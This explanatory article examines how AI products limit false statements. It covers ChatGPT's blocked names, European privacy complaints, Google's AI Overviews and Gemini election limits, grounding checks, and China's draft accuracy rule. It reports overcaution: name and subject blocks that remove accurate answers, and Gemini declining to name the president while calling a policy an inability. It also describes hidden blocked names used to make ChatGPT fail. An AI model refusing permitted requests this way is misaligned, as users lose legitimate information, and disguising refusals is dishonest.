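A filter that matches names can't distinguish the person who complained from everyone else with the same name. Ars Technica estimates that hundreds or thousands of people are called David Mayer, and gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list. If one of 30 pupils has a blocked name, the teacher can't get help with any of the list.

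Name matching had already caused problems for one David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used his name as an alias. The historian had trouble with travel, bank transactions and academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI wouldn't tell The New York Times whether ChatGPT's block was related to his case.

A filter on names also lets outsiders make the product fail. Ars Technica describes a demonstration by Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, in which a barely legible name in an image of a maths problem stopped ChatGPT from working on the problem, and the user might never find out why. A website's owner could similarly add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

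The block removed accurate information about the people named, along with the false claims. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against the law professor Jonathan Turley, set on a trip to Alaska that never took place, and had cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complains that OpenAI seems to have erased him instead of the error. Users who asked about him could no longer read the accusation, but they also couldn't learn that he teaches law at George Washington University.

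### How much is known about the reasons

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, which explains why it removed that name from the filter. Neither statement explains why the filter included the other five names.

Benj Edwards argues in the Ars Technica article that the filter began with Hood's complaint in 2023 and that OpenAI probably added the other names after complaints about invented facts. Mike Masnick disagrees in Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. He thinks Edwards offers only the speculation that was already circulating, and objects to the headline's claim that "we know why". Edwards replied in the comments that the filter exists to prevent false statements about people, and that OpenAI reads his articles and hasn't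 disputed this one.

The public evidence is much stronger for some names than for others.

| Name | Known reason for a block |
|---|---|
| Brian Hood, mayor | Threatened to sue over a false criminal record |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Wrote publicly about a false harassment claim, but didn't sue |
| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection expert | Wrote about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
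| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | None; he says he never asked for a block |
| David Faber, news anchor | None |
| David Mayer | None; OpenAI calls it a mistake |

Edwards is probably right about Hood, and his explanation is plausible for Turley and Scorza. Masnick's criticism holds for the other three. A defamation claim also didn't always lead to a block. When Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI, ChatGPT wrote it normally. OpenAI's silence adds little support for Edwards's explanation, since the company told The New York Times that it doesn't comment on individual cases.

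### Whether the block is still in place

By 3 December 2024, ChatGPT could write "David Mayer" again. Entrepreneur found that it now asked which David Mayer the user meant, which is a much better response to a shared name. The other five names still produced errors.

The campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked ChatGPT about Turley in April 2025 and repeatedly got the old error message. The group interpreted the block as political censorship of a conservative, because ChatGPT answered at length about one of Turley's opponents. But the list of blocked names also included people not known as conservatives, and Turley doubts that OpenAI was retaliating against him. Models and filters have changed a lot since the test, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in late 2026.

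The case shows how a fixed rule can block harmless requests, but gives almost no idea of how often this happens. AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* records three press reports and no count of affected users. People compiled the list of names by trying names and posting the results, so it could include only names that somebody thought to try. A Techdirt reader had pointed out Hood's block about a year and a half before the story spread. The public might never have noticed a filter containing the names of a thousand private individuals, though if it contained only these six names, it affected a tiny share of all conversations.

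### Correcting a statement or blocking a person

Two privacy complaints in Europe concern whether blocking is an adequate response to a false statement about a person. Noyb, a nonprofit founded by the Austrian activist and lawyer Max Schrems, filed both. They rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors.

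The first complaint, from April 2024, concerns a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. OpenAI said it could block data on certain prompts, such as the person's name, but only by filtering all information about that person.

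A third option was for ChatGPT to answer "I don't know" when asked for the date, and noyb criticises it for not doing so. This would have prevented the error without hiding other information. But it requires a model to detect when it lacks the information, and models in 2024 were worse at that than the best models are now.

The second complaint concerns a far more harmful error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), he has never faced a criminal charge, but the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons. The complaint asks the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about him.

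noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that a block only hides the false data from users, while the law also covers data a company processes internally. This is convincing if the model has stored the false statement, but less so if it makes up the answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* makes a similar point, that a chatbot can produce false information about someone without having stored it. There may then be no particular record to delete.

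ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI let it search the web for people. Search prevented this error without reducing coverage, but there may be few accurate pages about a private person. The privacy group noyb also notes that the false data may still be in the model.

Neither complaint has produced a ruling. Austria's regulator decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the first, and by January 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission was handling it, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Irish regulator also took the lead on Holmen's case in June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026.

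There is also little precedent on whether a block counts as a correction. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI, which was the only final European privacy decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Even if the court had upheld the fine, it would have done little to settle the question, because the fine concerned matters such as the legal basis for training and the lack of age checks.

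### Google's limits on AI Overviews

Google has mostly restricted subjects and types of question rather than names. In May 2024 it launched AI Overviews for all users in the United States. These are model-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Within days, people were sharing summaries that recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating rocks every day. The glue advice came from an old joke on a forum, and the rock advice came from a satirical article.

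Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, announced on 30 May that Google had improved its detection of nonsensical questions, reduced its use of satire and forum advice, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of question where they hadn't been helpful. She also said that Google aimed not to show them for hard news and had tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions.

Some of these changes improved the sources, which can remove an error and still leave the user with a summary. Others restricted when summaries appear, which removes good summaries along with bad ones. BrightEdge, a company that tracks search results for marketers, reported that the share of its tracked searches with an overview fell by more than a third during June 2024, from about 11% to about 7%. But BrightEdge couldn't separate the effect of the safety changes from Google's other adjustments, and its searches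 weren't a random sample of what people type.

Losing an overview also matters less than losing a chatbot's answer. Someone who gets no overview still gets a page of links and can open a hospital's website, whereas someone who asked ChatGPT about Turley got an error that ended the conversation. The same rate of false blocks can therefore do much more harm in one product than in another.

In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported another health error. Google's overviews gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for the patient's age or sex, which could lead someone with liver disease to think they were healthy. Google then removed the overviews for some of the questions the newspaper had identified, but similar questions worded differently still produced them. A narrow block like this avoids removing many accurate overviews but fixes only reported errors. A ban on all overviews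 about blood tests would catch more errors but also remove accurate explanations of what each test measures.

### Gemini and elections

Google's chatbot, Gemini, has a broad restriction on election questions. Google announced the policy in December 2023 and applied it in many countries during 2024, a year of major elections. When users asked about a candidate or party, Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer and suggested Google Search.

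This refusal trigger depends on the subject, regardless of what the model knows. It blocks nearly all answers on a restricted subject, including simple facts. In March 2025, months after the US presidential election, the news site TechCrunch found that Gemini still declined many political questions and sometimes wouldn't name the sitting president. The model could probably have named the president correctly most of the time, because a president's name appears constantly in news and reference works.

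The restriction is still defensible, because a wrong polling date could cause someone to miss an election and a search engine can send voters to an official page. The risk of such serious harm can justify declining to answer even when the model is usually right, but this argument is much stronger for polling dates and registration deadlines than for the name of the president.

Gemini's wording was a separate problem, because "I'm still learning how to answer this question" presents a policy decision as an inability.

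### Source checks sold to businesses

Companies that build their own assistants can buy a ready-made truthfulness constraint. These products usually check the answer against a source the customer supplies, which is a narrower test than whether the answer is true. If a company's handbook gives the wrong holiday allowance, an assistant that repeats the mistake will pass the check.

Amazon added one such check, contextual grounding, to its Bedrock service in 2024. It gives each response two scores between 0 and 1, one for support from the source and one for relevance to the question. In an example from Amazon's documentation, the source names the capitals of the United Kingdom and Japan, and the user asks for Japan's capital. The response "The capital of Japan is London" is unsupported, and "The capital of the UK is London" is supported but doesn't answer the question.

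The customer sets a threshold for each score. If both are set to 0.6, the service blocks any response that scores lower on either and shows a fixed message instead. Amazon allows thresholds from 0 to 0.99 but not 1, because a threshold of 1 would block all content. A threshold of 0.99 could still block nearly all of it.

The documentation listed summaries, paraphrases and question answering as supported uses, and excluded conversational question answering and chatbots. The exclusion matters because many customers would most want the check in a chatbot. It makes technical sense, though, because a reply such as "Yes, the second one" depends on earlier messages, and a check that compares it with a source document may find nothing to support it.

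Google's equivalent for developers, the check grounding API, scores each claim in an answer and returns citations for the supported ones. It treats each sentence as one claim and requires support for all of it. In an example from Google's documentation, a sentence correctly names Google's two founders but wrongly says the company was founded in 1975, so the whole sentence counts as unsupported.

If a developer uses that result to delete text, the user loses the founders' names as well as the date. The loss depends partly on writing style, because a model that puts one fact in each sentence would lose only the sentence with the date. By default, Google's service cites a source for a claim only when the support score is at least 0.6, and a higher threshold gives fewer but stronger citations. The customer decides whether to delete an unsupported sentence, mark it or show it unchanged, so the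 same score can lead to very different side effects.

The documentation explains what a threshold does but doesn't say how many correct answers a given setting would block in a customer's product.

### China's draft rule and the final text

China came close to making truthfulness a legal duty for everything a model writes. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI services. Under Article 4, generated content should be true and accurate, and providers should take measures to prevent false information. The regulator asked for public comments, and in July it and six other agencies published a softer version, which took effect on 15 August.

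| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Type of service | No distinction in the accuracy rule | Measures depend on the characteristics of the service |
| Prohibited falsehoods | False information | False and harmful information |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
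| Retraining after prohibited output | Within three months | No fixed deadline |

The first change required providers to make an effort rather than achieve a result. Under the draft, one wrong birthday would have broken the rule, however careful the provider had been. A general chatbot could have met that standard only by answering almost nothing. The final text is closer to Evans and colleagues' standard, which forbids only negligent falsehoods.

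The second change matters for fiction because the draft, read literally, would have prohibited short stories, which consist largely of content that isn't true. The regulator may never have intended that, but a cautious company might have restricted creative writing anyway. The final rule refers to the type of service, so an app that writes novels could have different safeguards from one that answers medical questions.

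The agencies didn't publish a reason for each change. The final text puts more emphasis on encouraging innovation and exempts companies and institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China, which suggests that economic concerns played a part. Another likely reason is that the original rule was technically impossible to follow. Since the draft never took effect, nobody could measure how much it would have reduced coverage.

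The final text also kept the draft's bans on content such as calls to overthrow the state. A Chinese chatbot that refuses a political question may therefore be following those bans, in which case its refusal is safety-based rather than a side effect of a truthfulness constraint like the accuracy rule.
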